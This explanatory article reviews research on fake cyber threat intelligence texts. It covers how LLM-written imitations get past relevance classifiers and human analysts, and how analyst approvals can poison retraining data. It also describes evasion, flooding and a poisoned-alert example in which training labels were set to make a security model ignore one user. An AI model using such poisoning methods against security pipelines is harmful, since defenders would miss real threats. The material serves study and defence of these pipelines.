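# Fake security texts: how they get past analysts and corrupt threat classifiers

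## How can a stranger's text end up in a threat classifier's training data?

Threat intelligence is information about attackers, their methods and software vulnerabilities that organisations share to help defenders. Some of it is lists of hostile internet addresses, but much of it is prose, such as company reports, blog entries, forum threads and social media posts. No security team can read all of that, so some teams use a relevance classifier, a model that labels each text as security-related (positive) or not (negative), and show only the positives to a human analyst. If the team then adds the texts that analysts approve to the data it uses to retrain the classifier, an outsider's text can become training data. Security researchers call the deliberate corruption of training data "poisoning". Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira tested such an attack on a classifier of security tweets in *False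 Alarms, Real Damage* (2025, revised January 2026).

### Why security teams read strangers' posts

*NLP-Based Techniques for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Arazzi, Arikkat and colleagues, 2023) describes producing threat intelligence as a six-phase cycle: planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and feedback. Executives use strategic intelligence, which covers trends and attackers' intentions, to decide where to spend money. Most of the daily readers have more technical jobs. SANS Institute's *91% of CISOs Value Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) summarizes the security-training company's survey of 401 professionals. In the survey, routine security operations were the most common use of threat intelligence, at 71%, and most formal intelligence teams had fewer than four full-time staff.

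These small teams depend heavily on outside material. *SANS 2025 CTI Survey* (Brown and Sfakianakis, 2025) found that 90% of respondents collect external data and 64% collect internal data, and that collection now extends to social media and Telegram channels. SANS Institute reported that the use of closed or dark-web sources rose from 27% in 2023 to 48% in 2024.

Speed is a large part of the attraction. Shafee and colleagues cite a lead of up to 148 days between a tweet about a vulnerability and its entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, the official catalogue. That figure appears in Dionísio, Alves and colleagues (2019), *Cyberthreat Detection from Twitter using Deep Neural Networks*, and looks like a slip. Their table of examples pairs a tweet of 1 March 2017 about a flaw in a Red Hat product with a database entry of 27 July 2018. The gap is 513 days, or 148 if one overlooks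 the change of year. CIRCL's *CVE-2017-2632 (GCVE-0-2017-2632)* (2018), a public record of the same flaw, has the same publication date as the database entry. It also links to an advisory that Red Hat numbered in 2017, so the tweet came before the database entry but perhaps not before the manufacturer's advisory.

Leads of that size are rare. Alves, Andongabo and colleagues (2020), in *Follow the blue bird*, matched tweets by hand to 9,093 vulnerabilities that had popular names. Only 89 of them, just under 1%, appeared on Twitter before they appeared in a database. For 70 of those, the lead was thirty days or less, and the two longest leads were 371 and 528 days. About 85% appeared on Twitter and in a database on the same day. GCN (2020) reported on another study, which found that nearly a quarter of the vulnerabilities discussed on social media between 2015 and 2017 appeared there first,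 with an average lead of 87 days. That study covered Reddit and GitHub as well as Twitter, and the two samples differ too much for a direct comparison. Still, attackers were already exploiting some of the 89 vulnerabilities that appeared on Twitter first.

A case from August 2018 shows why tweets are an appealing source. On the 24th, a Twitter user published a working attack on the Windows task scheduler before the vulnerability had an official number. Dionísio and colleagues ran the tweet through their system, which flagged it as relevant and identified Windows as the affected product. They report that the official notice came on 9 September.

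Teams then turn to automation because there is so much text to read. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) cites companies that cut their raw intake of vulnerability information by 95%, and the 350 real reports used in the study were about 3,000 words each.

### One post through the pipeline

Shafee and colleagues' five-stage pipeline is a composite of published systems. Suppose a stranger posts this on X (formerly Twitter) about an invented email program: "Fernleaf Mail 3.2 lets a logged-in user sort drafts by colour. Performance rating 10/10." The post is structured like a vulnerability notice, including a score out of ten, but it has no security content.

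A stranger's text must first be collected, and whether that happens depends largely on the team's policy. The system that Dionísio and colleagues built collects tweets only from accounts its operators have chosen, and keeps only those that mention a product the operators run. It would not collect a stranger's post unless the stranger had taken over one of the chosen accounts. Shafee and colleagues examine a looser policy, in which a team also gathers text from unverified sources. They defend it by arguing that lists of trusted sources go out of date and that attackers sometimes compromise the sources on them.

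The next step is automated analysis. Shafee and colleagues' main target was a later classifier from the same research group (Bessani and Ferreira co-wrote both papers). It is a convolutional neural network, which slides small pattern detectors along the words of a tweet and turns the strongest matches into a probability that the tweet is relevant. The 2019 version passes on tweets that score above a threshold and drops the rest. On average, it correctly identified 94% of relevant tweets and 91% of irrelevant ones. A second network then tags the names of companies, products, versions and vulnerabilities so that the system can assemble an alert.

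If the Fernleaf post scores as relevant, it reaches the monitoring and validation stage, where it appears on a dashboard and an analyst confirms or rejects it. Confirmed alerts go into standard sharing formats. A scoring stage assigns a severity (how much damage the threat could do) and a priority (how soon someone should respond). In the last stage, action, the team uses the intelligence to patch software, search past alerts, or link incidents to known attackers.

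In that last stage, texts that analysts confirmed are also added to the training set with the label "positive", and the team retrains the classifier. Nobody decides on the label separately, because approving the alert also sets the label. Once an analyst approves a text about colour-sorting in an email program, the next version of the model is trained on it as an example of security text.

Analysts see only the texts that the classifier passes, so their corrections can remove false alarms but cannot recover a genuine warning that the classifier rejected. A text that fails at the second stage never enters the training data.

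### Four fakes and one genuine notice

A security text can be fake in several ways, which affect a classifier differently. The examples below pretend that Fernleaf Mail is a real product and that this notice about it is genuine: "Fernleaf Mail 3.1 lets a logged-in user read other people's drafts. Version 3.2 fixes it."

| Kind | Example | About security? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False report | "Fernleaf Mail 3.2 still exposes drafts. There is no fix." | Yes | No |
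| Imitation text | "Fernleaf Mail 3.2 lets a logged-in user sort drafts by colour. Performance rating 10/10." | No | Beside the point |
| Variant text, paraphrased | "Anyone logged in to Fernleaf Mail 3.1 can open drafts that belong to others. Update to 3.2." | Yes | Yes |
| Variant text, details swapped | "Oakrow Chat 5.0 lets a logged-in user read other people's drafts. Version 5.1 fixes it." | Yes | Almost certainly not |

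A relevance classifier sorts texts by topic and cannot check whether they are true. "Positive" is therefore the correct label for a false report, however damaging, and only an imitation text is mislabeled when the classifier accepts it. Shafee and colleagues name the texts by their correct labels, so an imitation text is a FaN ("fake true negative") and a variant text is a FaP ("fake true positive"). Their general definition of fake text includes misleading claims about real vulnerabilities, and the example they give is a false report, but they poisoned the classifier only with imitations. Their retraining results concern confusion about what counts as security text and do not measure what happens when a team believes a lie about a product it runs.

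### Evasion, flooding and poisoning

Evasion means getting a trained model to mislabel an input. Shafee and colleagues write the attacker's aim as a search for the text x̂ that maximises Loss(f(x̂), y), where f is the classifier and y is the correct label (0 for not security-related, 1 for security-related). The loss, binary cross-entropy, grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. For an imitation text, where y is 0, the loss is −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability that the classifier assigns to "security-related". It rises from 0.69 at p = 0.5 to about 3.5 at p = 0.97. In the experiments, they had a language model write whole texts and counted how many the classifier accepted, rather than solving the formula.

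Flooding means sending so many deceptive texts that analysts cannot find the real ones. It wastes defenders' time and can hide an attack in progress. Attackers can use imitation texts or variants of real ones. Thirty paraphrases of one real warning, for example, take thirty times as long to clear as a single warning.

The third attack, poisoning, changes the model itself. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the usual division, in which evasion happens when a model is used and poisoning happens when it is trained. Its definition of poisoning, taken from the US standards agency NIST, is broader and includes data that a model consults while it runs. *AuthRank* (2025) uses the broader sense for language models that look up reports from open threat feeds.

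In the feedback loop, an imitation text has to evade the classifier before it can poison the training data. The classifier must label it positive for an analyst to see it, and the analyst must agree for it to enter the training set with the wrong label. These are separate errors with separate probabilities, although *False Alarms, Real Damage* treats the second as a continuation of the first. If a classifier labeled 90% of an attacker's texts positive and analysts approved 10% of those, 9% of the attacker's texts would enter the training set.

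Evidence from malware detection supports the idea that the wrong label causes the harm. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026) describes a detector that learns from a stream of incoming program files. Training on disguised malicious files labeled "benign" reduced the share of malware it caught to 86% in the worst case. The paper reports that performance stayed stable when the files were labeled correctly, but it gives no figures for that result.

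Shafee and colleagues also call evasion a prerequisite for flooding. That claim is too strong for variant texts, which fill the dashboard even though the classifier is right to pass them. Variants could even affect training without any wrong labels, by making some topics far more common in the data than in the world. Shafee and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test it.

An integrity attack is meant to cause chosen errors while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour alone, whereas an availability attack is meant to degrade the model generally until it is no longer worth using. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) gives an example of an integrity attack. Its training set combined 1,000 ordinary alerts with 100 malicious ones, all from a user named Alice and all labelled "benign", so that the model would learn to overlook Alice in particular. The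 retraining experiment in *False Alarms, Real Damage* belongs with the availability attacks, since it recorded a broad loss of accuracy. A team that checks its classifier against a fixed set of test texts has a fair chance of noticing general decline, but it may miss an error confined to one user or product because the test may never cover that case.

### Counting a classifier's mistakes

Every claim about these attacks rests on four counts. Suppose that a classifier reads 1,000 texts, of which 400 are about security.

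| | Labelled positive | Labelled negative |
|---|---|---|
| Security-related (400) | 360 true positives | 40 false negatives |
| Not security-related (600) | 60 false positives | 540 true negatives |

Precision is the share of positive labels that are correct, here 360 of 420, or 0.86. Recall is the share of security-related texts that the classifier labelled positive, here 360 of 400, or 0.90. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.88, and it is low if either one is low. The false positive rate is the share of texts unrelated to security that the classifier labelled positive, here 60 of 600, or 10%.

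Now an attacker adds 100 imitation texts, and the classifier accepts 90 of them. False positives rise from 60 to 150. Precision drops to 0.71 and F1 to 0.79, while recall stays at 0.90 because the genuine warnings are unchanged. The false positive rate is 21% over all 700 negative texts, but 90% over the attacker's texts alone. Shafee and colleagues report the success of their evasion attack the second way, using only imitation texts. Their rates therefore measure how often a fake succeeds, not the share of false alarms on an ordinary day.

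Poisoning can also lower a classifier's recall, because retraining changes how it handles every text, including genuine warnings. Evasion cannot have this effect because it leaves the model, and therefore its treatment of real warnings, unchanged.

### What the attacker knows and what the victim must do

Shafee and colleagues divide an attacker's knowledge into five items: the training data, the model's features, the learning algorithm, the objective it optimises, and the trained parameters. Their attacker has no direct access to any of these, which makes this a black-box attack. The attacker can still collect public security text that probably overlaps with the training data, guess the rest from common practice, and build a substitute model to practise on. Evasion requires little of this attacker. Shafee and colleagues rate poisoning as the hardest of the three attacks, because it takes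 persistence over many rounds and a varied supply of texts that fool both people and software.

The attacker had more advantages in the experiments than in that description. Shafee and colleagues made their imitation texts from the same public collection of 31,281 tweets used to train the victim classifier, and they revised their method until that classifier accepted more than 80% of the results. A real outsider would have to test texts on a substitute classifier and hope that the victim accepted them too.

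*ARBITRA (2026)*, which deals with software that extracts attack techniques from reports, also assumes an attacker who controls only text. The attacker can alter a report before it enters the system, which takes reports as its primary input.

The largest assumption is that the victim retrains on text collected from the open internet. Shafee and colleagues concede that this may not hold where an outside supplier trains the model on curated data from other sources. A team using such a model is still open to evasion and flooding, but its analysts' mistakes don't get into the model.

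Nobody seems to have counted how many teams retrain this way. Shafee and colleagues cite one source for the existence of such loops, a 2020 web page by the security vendor zvelo. In the 2026 SANS Institute survey, 45% of organisations used AI in their threat-intelligence work, mostly to summarise data and write reports, and 49% gathered no systematic feedback on how effective the work was. Brown and Sfakianakis also asked about collecting intelligence to train models, but their question combined current use with plans. In *A SoK for SoCs*, Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) surveyed 18 practitioners who produce and share threat intelligence, and only five used machine learning for it. That survey is small and covers a related task, but together these figures suggest that few teams retrain their own classifiers on their analysts' approvals.

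## How have researchers made fake security texts, and why do classifiers accept them?

Most of the published evidence on writing fake security texts comes from two groups. In 2021, Ranade and colleagues adapted a small language model to security prose. Shafee and colleagues later used ordinary chatbots and also measured how often classifiers accepted the output.

### Four ways to write a fake

In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, Ranade, Piplai and colleagues (2021) started from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. GPT-2 had learned from eight million web pages, few of which described attacks in technical detail, so the researchers trained it further on 1,000 articles from the news site Krebs on Security, 16,000 vulnerability records and 500 technical reports on persistent attackers. When given a genuine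 opening sentence, the adapted model continued it with invented material.

Some of the model's inventions were small and specific. It placed APT41, a Chinese state espionage group, in Moscow. In a notice about a WordPress quiz plug-in, it named the right product but gave the wrong version and the wrong kind of attack. These reports are false but still about security, so "positive" would be the correct label from a relevance classifier. Ranade and colleagues targeted a database of linked facts extracted from reports, not a relevance classifier, and the database stored the invented claims next to the true ones.

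Shafee and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini only instructions, with no further training, whereas the 2021 method needed a specialised collection of documents and 23 hours of training. They generated one imitation text for each of the 11,074 security-related tweets in the public collection. They had also tried two of Meta's open Llama 3 models, but dropped them because the texts were unrealistic and too similar to each other.

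For their flooding experiment, Shafee and colleagues added variant texts of both kinds. An older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, paraphrased each of the 11,074 tweets ten times. They give the total as 11,074 when describing the method but as 110,740 in the results, which matches ten paraphrases per tweet. A program produced the other 23,547 variants without a language model, by replacing the names in a tweet with names of the same type from other tweets, such as one product or version number for another. People had already marked the names in this collection by hand, which is one reason the researchers chose it.

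### What a perplexity of 35.9 measures

Ranade and colleagues give one automatic score for their adapted model, a perplexity of 35.9. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words (strictly, word fragments) and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. Suppose the model gave the four words of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.02 and 0.1. Their product is 0.0001, the fourth root of that is 0.1, and the perplexity is its reciprocal, 10. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. Perplexity is 1 for a perfect predictor and has no upper limit, so the range of 0 to 100 that Ranade and colleagues state cannot be right.

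They calculated the score on genuine security texts held back from training, so it measures how well the model predicts real security prose. It doesn't measure the quality of the fakes or whether their claims are true. The sentence that put APT41 in Moscow is fluent English about a plausible subject, and a model can be very good at producing such sentences while getting every fact wrong.

Ranade and colleagues' comparison with the unadapted GPT-2 doesn't help much either. The perplexity of 24 they cite for it comes from a paper on patent claims, and scores on different texts are not comparable, so the adapted model's higher (nominally worse) score doesn't show that it is the weaker model. They considered human judgement more informative than perplexity, and the security professionals they recruited believed most of the fakes.

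Low perplexity can even count against a text. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey of variety in language-model output, lists perplexity as one way researchers detect monotonous writing. A text that a model can predict very easily may be fluent or just monotonous.

### How often classifiers accepted the fakes

Shafee and colleagues tested imitation texts on the specialised network for security tweets and on the two chatbots, which they asked whether a text was about security. The rates below are the shares of imitation texts that each classifier wrongly labelled positive.

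| Classifier | Imitations of tweets | Imitations of report passages | Longer passages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised network | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 81% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 68% | 74% | 69% |

The chatbots did better than the specialised network but still performed poorly. GPT-4o accepted three-quarters of the tweet imitations, although it had also been used to generate such texts. The rates are averages over three runs. For the tweets, the 95% confidence intervals were 71% to 79% for GPT-4o and 65% to 71% for GPT-5-mini.

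Revising the method changed the chatbots' results more than the network's. The network accepted 87% of the first version of the imitations, already above the 80% target, while both chatbots accepted 51%.

The report passages come from AnnoCTR, a collection of 400 threat reports from 2020 to 2024. Shafee and colleagues sampled 2,000 passages, of which 1,500 were about as long as a tweet and 500 had between 256 and 1,000 characters. GPT-4o's acceptance rate, calculated back from the averages, was about 83% for the short imitations and 76% for the longer ones, so a little more text seems to have helped it spot fakes. The network did equally badly at both lengths. Even the longer passages were only paragraphs, and the experiment did not include any fake reports of several thousand words.

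GPT-5-mini is the newest model in these tests, and no one appears to have published the same test on a later one. The seven-point gap between the two chatbots on tweets is not enough to project a trend from. Mezzi and colleagues give another reason for caution about using a chatbot to screen texts. The three language models they tested on genuine threat reports were inconsistent and overconfident, and worked examples or further training only partly helped. If a model is confident when it is wrong, a team cannot catch those errors by setting aside its low-confidence answers.

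The flooding experiment used only the specialised network.

| Kind of text | Number tested | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation texts | 9,734 | 9,402 | 97% |
| Variant texts, paraphrased | 110,740 | 97,865 | 88% |
| Variant texts, details swapped | 23,547 | 19,266 | 82% |

Shafee and colleagues also give the first of these results as 85%, using a different denominator. The chatbot wrote 11,074 imitations, reviewers discarded 1,340 that did not look enough like security writing, and the network accepted 9,402 of the remaining 9,734. That is 97% of the texts kept and 85% of the texts generated. The 85% counts texts that got past both the reviewers and the network, so it is not the network's own error rate. The network's error rate on all 11,074 texts could be anywhere from 85% to 97%, depending on how many of the discarded texts it would have accepted.

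The network should accept the variant texts. It accepted a smaller share of them than the 94% of relevant tweets that the 2019 version found in ordinary use, but it would still reject only one or two of every ten texts from an attacker trying to fill a dashboard.

### Why looking like a notice is enough

Shafee and colleagues attribute the errors to surface cues (vocabulary, identifiers and sentence structure). The design of the specialised network makes this plausible. In the 2019 version, each pattern detector covers a few neighbouring words, usually three, five or seven. Dionísio and colleagues explain that a detector's strongest match indicates only whether a pattern is present. The network mostly loses where the pattern stood and what it referred to. The clean-up before this step removes most special characters but deliberately keeps those that occur in version numbers and identifiers.

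The training data probably didn't require the network to learn more than the format of a vulnerability notice. Its negative examples were real tweets that mentioned a monitored product but weren't relevant to its security, and people seldom use that format for other news, such as a colour-sorting feature. If almost everything in that format really was a vulnerability notice, a network could score well by learning the format alone, and the problem would show only when someone deliberately put other content in that format.

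The flooding results fit that account. The network accepted 97% of the imitation texts, which keep the form of a notice but lose its meaning. It accepted only 88% of the paraphrases, which say the same thing as the originals in a different form, even though it had learned from the collection that contained those originals. A classifier that went by meaning should have accepted more of the paraphrases than the imitations. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Shafee and colleagues had revised the imitations against this same network and reviewers had removed the weakest, while nobody selected the paraphrases. The network also rejected 18% of the texts with swapped details, although these keep both the form and the topic, which suggests that particular product names influenced it too.

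Short word patterns can't fully explain why GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini accept fake texts, because these models process a sentence as a whole. Shafee and colleagues apply the surface-cue explanation to them too, but did not test it, for example by removing one cue at a time and measuring the acceptance rate. Some of the imitation texts may also have deserved to be labeled security-related. The example in their paper describes a harmless upgrade but includes an invented number in the format of the CVE list, the public register of vulnerabilities. A careful reader might well call that text security-related, since the register lists only vulnerabilities.

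It is unknown how many of the fake texts still contain real security content. Shafee and colleagues report that early imitations often let such content through and that later versions reduced the problem. Their reviewers removed texts that did not resemble security writing, but the paper describes no check for texts that still had some security content. Accepting one of those counts as a classifier error, so the reported error rates could be somewhat too high. A comparison with honest release notes would also have been useful. If GPT-4o labels many of those as security-related, its errors have more to do with technical prose in general than with deception.

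### An AUC that does not fit the test

A false positive rate depends on the threshold at which a classifier switches from "no" to "yes". Shafee and colleagues therefore also report the specialised network's AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen security text higher than a randomly chosen text of the other class. Perfect ranking gives 1 and random scoring gives 0.5. They report 0.523 and conclude that the network could barely tell genuine security texts from fakes.

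But only half of the negative texts in that test were fakes. The test set had 11,074 genuine security texts, 5,000 imitation texts and 5,000 ordinary non-security texts. Because the two groups of negatives are equally large, the overall AUC is the average of two separate ones:

AUC = ½ × AUC(ordinary texts) + ½ × AUC(imitation texts)

The 2019 version was 94% accurate on relevant tweets and 91% accurate on irrelevant ones, which implies an AUC of roughly 0.93 or more on ordinary text. A reasonable assumption is 0.97. If the network could not tell the imitations from genuine warnings at all, the second term would be 0.5 and the overall AUC would be about 0.74.

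For the average to fall to 0.523, the AUC on the imitations would have to be about 0.08, which means the network would score an imitation above a genuine warning in more than nine comparisons out of ten. That could happen if the imitations looked more typical of security writing than genuine warnings do. But the ROC curve would then stay almost flat until the network had accepted half of the negatives, and rise steeply after that. Shafee and colleagues instead describe a curve close to the diagonal, as random scoring produces.

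Their other summary figure, average precision, has the same problem. It is precision averaged over all levels of recall, and it was 0.533. Random scoring would give about 0.525, because genuine security texts make up 52.5% of the test set. If only the imitations had confused the network, average precision would have been close to 0.69.

If these numbers are correct, the network was also guessing on ordinary text, which evasion cannot cause. A mistake in the test or in the description of the test set seems more likely, and the AUC is poor evidence until someone resolves it. The 97% false positive rate is a separate measurement that does not depend on the AUC.

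### Why near-copies are easy to catch

Fakes that closely resemble one another are much less useful to an attacker, because software can group or delete them without analysing their meaning. In *Processing Tweets for Cybersecurity Threat Awareness*, Alves, Bettini and colleagues (2019) built a monitor called SYNAPSE that groups similar tweets and shows the analyst one from each group. In tests on more than 195,000 tweets from 80 accounts, grouping left 21 alerts for every 100 tweets that the classifier had labelled relevant. However, one group in the paper contains tweets about two different flaws in the same Cisco product, so an analyst who saw only the representative tweet could have missed one.

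This matters for the flooding results, which count only the texts that the classifier accepted. Shafee and colleagues did not group the accepted texts or measure how long analysts needed to clear them. Perfect grouping would reduce the 97,865 accepted paraphrases to at most 11,074 alerts, one for each original tweet.

Developers of language models filter their training data in a similar way. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes breaking each text into every run of seven consecutive characters and comparing the resulting sets. Changing one word in a long text leaves most of the runs intact, so the filter still detects the copy. The report acknowledges that a paraphrase may share very few runs with its original and get through. *DecomposeRL* (2026), a system that checks factual claims, had the same problem with its training data, so its developers added a comparison of embeddings.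 An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two embeddings match. It is 1 when the directions are the same and near 0 for unrelated texts. *DecomposeRL* discards a training claim if its similarity to an earlier one is 0.70 or higher.

### Measuring variety

The same comparisons can measure how varied a whole set of texts is. Take three imitation texts of six words each:

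- A: "Fernleaf Mail sorts drafts by colour"
- B: "Fernleaf Mail sorts drafts by date"
- C: "Unsent messages now have coloured groups"

One simple measure is the share of word sequences that are distinct. Each text has five two-word sequences, for a total of fifteen. A and B have four in common, so eleven are distinct, and the score is 11/15, or 0.73.

Another measure is the average overlap between pairs of texts. *The Geometry of Creative Variability* (2025) divides the number of different words that two texts share by the number of different words across both, then subtracts the result from 1 to get a distance. For embeddings, the distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity. The embedding similarities in this table are invented for illustration.

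| Pair | Shared words / all words | Word distance | Embedding similarity | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5/7 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| A and C | 0/12 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| B and C | 0/12 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Average | | 0.76 | | 0.20 |

C describes almost the same feature as A. The embeddings reflect this similarity, but by word distance the two texts are unrelated. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) cites earlier findings that automatic measures generally capture surface form better than meaning. This makes it harder to tell whether a batch of fakes is varied or merely reworded.

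Some embedding-based measures capture variety better than others. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, compared 21 of them on data whose variety they controlled. They distinguished the number of topics in a set, how evenly the texts are spread over those topics, and how far apart the topics are. A set of a thousand fakes would do badly on evenness if 990 of them concerned one email program, however many other products the last ten mentioned. The average distance in the table above is the most popular measure, but several others beat it on all three. Graph entropy, which is calculated from a network of links between the texts' embeddings, did best overall.

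Text length can also distort diversity scores. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) found that longer texts tend to look more repetitive, particularly on measures that count distinct words, and advises against comparing scores for texts of different lengths. Any comparison between tweet-sized fakes and longer passages would need to account for length.

### How varied are the fakes?

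Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests to each of 25 models, 50 times per request. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. If this holds for security texts, fakes from a single chatbot would tend to resemble one another, and an attacker who switched chatbots would gain less variety than expected.

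Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that those scores lack a proper baseline. Jiang and colleagues had used pairs of unrelated answers as a baseline, which score around 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. Half of these pairs scored above 0.70, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8. Much of the apparent sameness therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it, since the original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. They also found that changing the instructions reliably increased measured variety, so defenders can't treat sameness as a fixed property of machine-written text.

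Work on poetry supports that last point. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems from 16 models and concluded that the models can write varied poems but usually don't. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) adds that variety means little if many outputs are bad. A fake security text would be bad if the classifier or the analyst rejected it. Generating more texts may also bring diminishing returns. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* cites evidence that each additional machine-written essay adds less variety to a collection than the one before, and that this decline is faster than for essays by people. None of this research used security texts.

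Shafee and colleagues did not apply any of the variety measures above to their imitation texts. They report a mean cosine similarity of 0.62 between the imitations and real security tweets, with most scores between 0.5 and 0.8, and describe this as moderate closeness. Because the figure compares fakes with real tweets and not with each other, thousands of nearly identical fakes could produce it. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how similar unrelated security tweets are, since 0.62 would indicate much more closeness if they scored 0.2 than if they scored 0.6.

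Their other evidence is indirect. It comes from gradients, which measure how sharply a classifier's loss would change if the numbers representing a text changed slightly. For the tweets, the variance of the gradients was 14% lower for the imitations (2.30 × 10⁻⁵) than for the real texts (2.67 × 10⁻⁵). For the report passages, the difference was 20%. Shafee and colleagues interpret the narrower spread as a sign of reduced variety and suggest that it might help detect fakes. They may be right, but the size of a gradient also depends on how confident the classifier is, so texts with quite different wording could produce the same narrow spread.

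The imitations must get some of their variety from the source tweets, since each imitation started from a different one. Security tweets often repeat one another, as the SYNAPSE results show, and the 11,074 source tweets probably describe far fewer separate flaws. Comparing the number of distinct word sequences and a few average distances for the imitations and the real tweets would show how much repetition the chatbot removed or added.

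## Can human analysts tell fake reports from real ones?

A text that gets past the classifier still needs an analyst's approval before it becomes training data. The best-known evidence on whether analysts can spot a fake comes from Ranade and colleagues, who tested the output of their adapted GPT-2 on security professionals. The review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (July 2026) still cites the experiment and notes that it had ten participants. In newer studies too, professionals do badly when they judge by the text alone. No published experiment seems to have measured how well they do with their usual checks.

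### Ten professionals and 560 verdicts

The participants worked at US defence contractors and had 2 to 30 years' experience, averaging 15. Ranade and colleagues took 56 genuine texts, cut each to at most 500 words, and had the model write a fake from each one's opening sentence. They divided the 112 texts into two sets so nobody saw both a genuine text and the fake made from it. Each participant then labelled 28 genuine texts and 28 fakes as true or fake, working alone and without search engines.

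| | Labelled true | Labelled fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine texts | 206 (73.6%) | 74 (26.4%) | 280 |
| Fake texts | 220 (78.6%) | 60 (21.4%) | 280 |

Participants were right 266 times out of 560, or 47.5%, slightly worse than a coin toss. The paper gives that figure but also states an accuracy of 36.8%. The lower figure is probably a mistake, because it equals 206 out of 560, which counts the genuine texts that participants accepted but leaves out the 60 fakes they caught. The introduction also overstates the result by saying that participants labelled "nearly all" of the fakes as true.

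The analysts also rejected 74 genuine texts. A team that reviewed its alerts with the same error rates would approve almost four-fifths of the fakes and discard about a quarter of its real warnings.

### Separating sensitivity from bias

Accuracy depends both on how well people can tell genuine texts from fakes and on how readily they answer "true". Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates these two factors. H is the share of genuine texts that people accept, and F is the share of fakes they accept. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

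sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity is 0 for someone who accepts real and fake texts equally often. A sensitivity of 1 corresponds to 69% accuracy if the person has no bias and half the texts are fake. Bias is 0 for someone who favors neither answer and negative for someone who leans towards answering "true".

For these participants, z(0.736) is 0.63 and z(0.786) is 0.79. Sensitivity is therefore −0.16 and bias is −0.71.

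The study is too small to establish that the fakes looked slightly more genuine than the genuine texts, as the negative sensitivity would suggest. If every verdict were independent, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity would run from about −0.39 to 0.07, and the real uncertainty is larger because the same ten people gave all the verdicts. The data are therefore compatible with no ability to tell fake from genuine. Even the top of the interval would mean only about 51% accuracy for an unbiased reader.

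The bias towards answering "true" is much clearer. Participants gave that answer 76% of the time, although half of the texts were fake. The paper does not report whether they knew the proportion. At work, this bias may be reasonable. If one report in a hundred is fake, a reader who can't tell the difference will be right 99% of the time by accepting everything. The habit becomes harmful when an attacker raises the share of fakes without the reader knowing.

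If 10% of the texts waiting for review were fake, and analysts accepted genuine and fake texts at the rates in the table, fakes would make up 10.6% of the approved texts. The review would take staff time without making the data any cleaner.

### What gave the fakes away

Participants seem to have judged the writing more than the claims. The fakes they caught contained more linguistic errors than the ones they believed, and they also tended to reject texts that gave little context. Most of the fakes linked unrelated products and attack methods, but participants usually accepted these if the sentences were well formed.

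In an article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, the same researchers acknowledged that readers could fact-check such examples. This is an important limit on the experiment, because an analyst with a browser could have compared the fake notice about a WordPress quiz plug-in with the official record. They also wrote that generated text often has subtle grammatical mistakes. That was a fair description of GPT-2, but a reader who relies on bad grammar to spot fakes will miss most of those written by later chatbots.

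Fact-checking also has limits, because it needs something to check against. *AuthRank* points out that completely new threat information is hard to verify. A team that reads social media to learn of vulnerabilities before the official databases list them will sometimes find no other record, which is poor evidence that a report is false. The Twitter study described earlier found that such cases are a small minority.

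### More readers, same result

In *What if, Behind the Curtain, There Is Only an LLM?*, Pietrzak, Mączka and Niemiec (2025) ran a similar test with TinyLlama, a small open language model they had adapted to threat reports. They selected 50 of its most realistic outputs and 50 genuine extracts, and asked 10 professional analysts and 11 cybersecurity students to label each as real or generated.

Average accuracy was 49.95%. Participants accepted 57.3% of the generated texts and 57.2% of the genuine ones, so their sensitivity was almost exactly zero. Their bias, about −0.18, was much weaker than that of the 2021 group.

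The individual scores also show no sign that anyone in the group could tell fake texts from real ones. A group with a few skilled readers and many guessers should have more varied scores than a group of guessers. The standard deviation was 5.08 percentage points, and pure guessing on 100 texts would give about 5. The highest score was 61%, from a student, while the luckiest of 21 guessers would typically get 59% or 60%. The analysts' scores ranged from 47% to 57%.

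Participants most often mistook generated texts for real ones when the texts had a personal voice or many technical terms and proper names. They were more suspicious of long lists. They also rejected genuine texts that contained strange names or little technical detail. These clues are weak because real malware often has a strange name and the first warning of a real threat may have few details.

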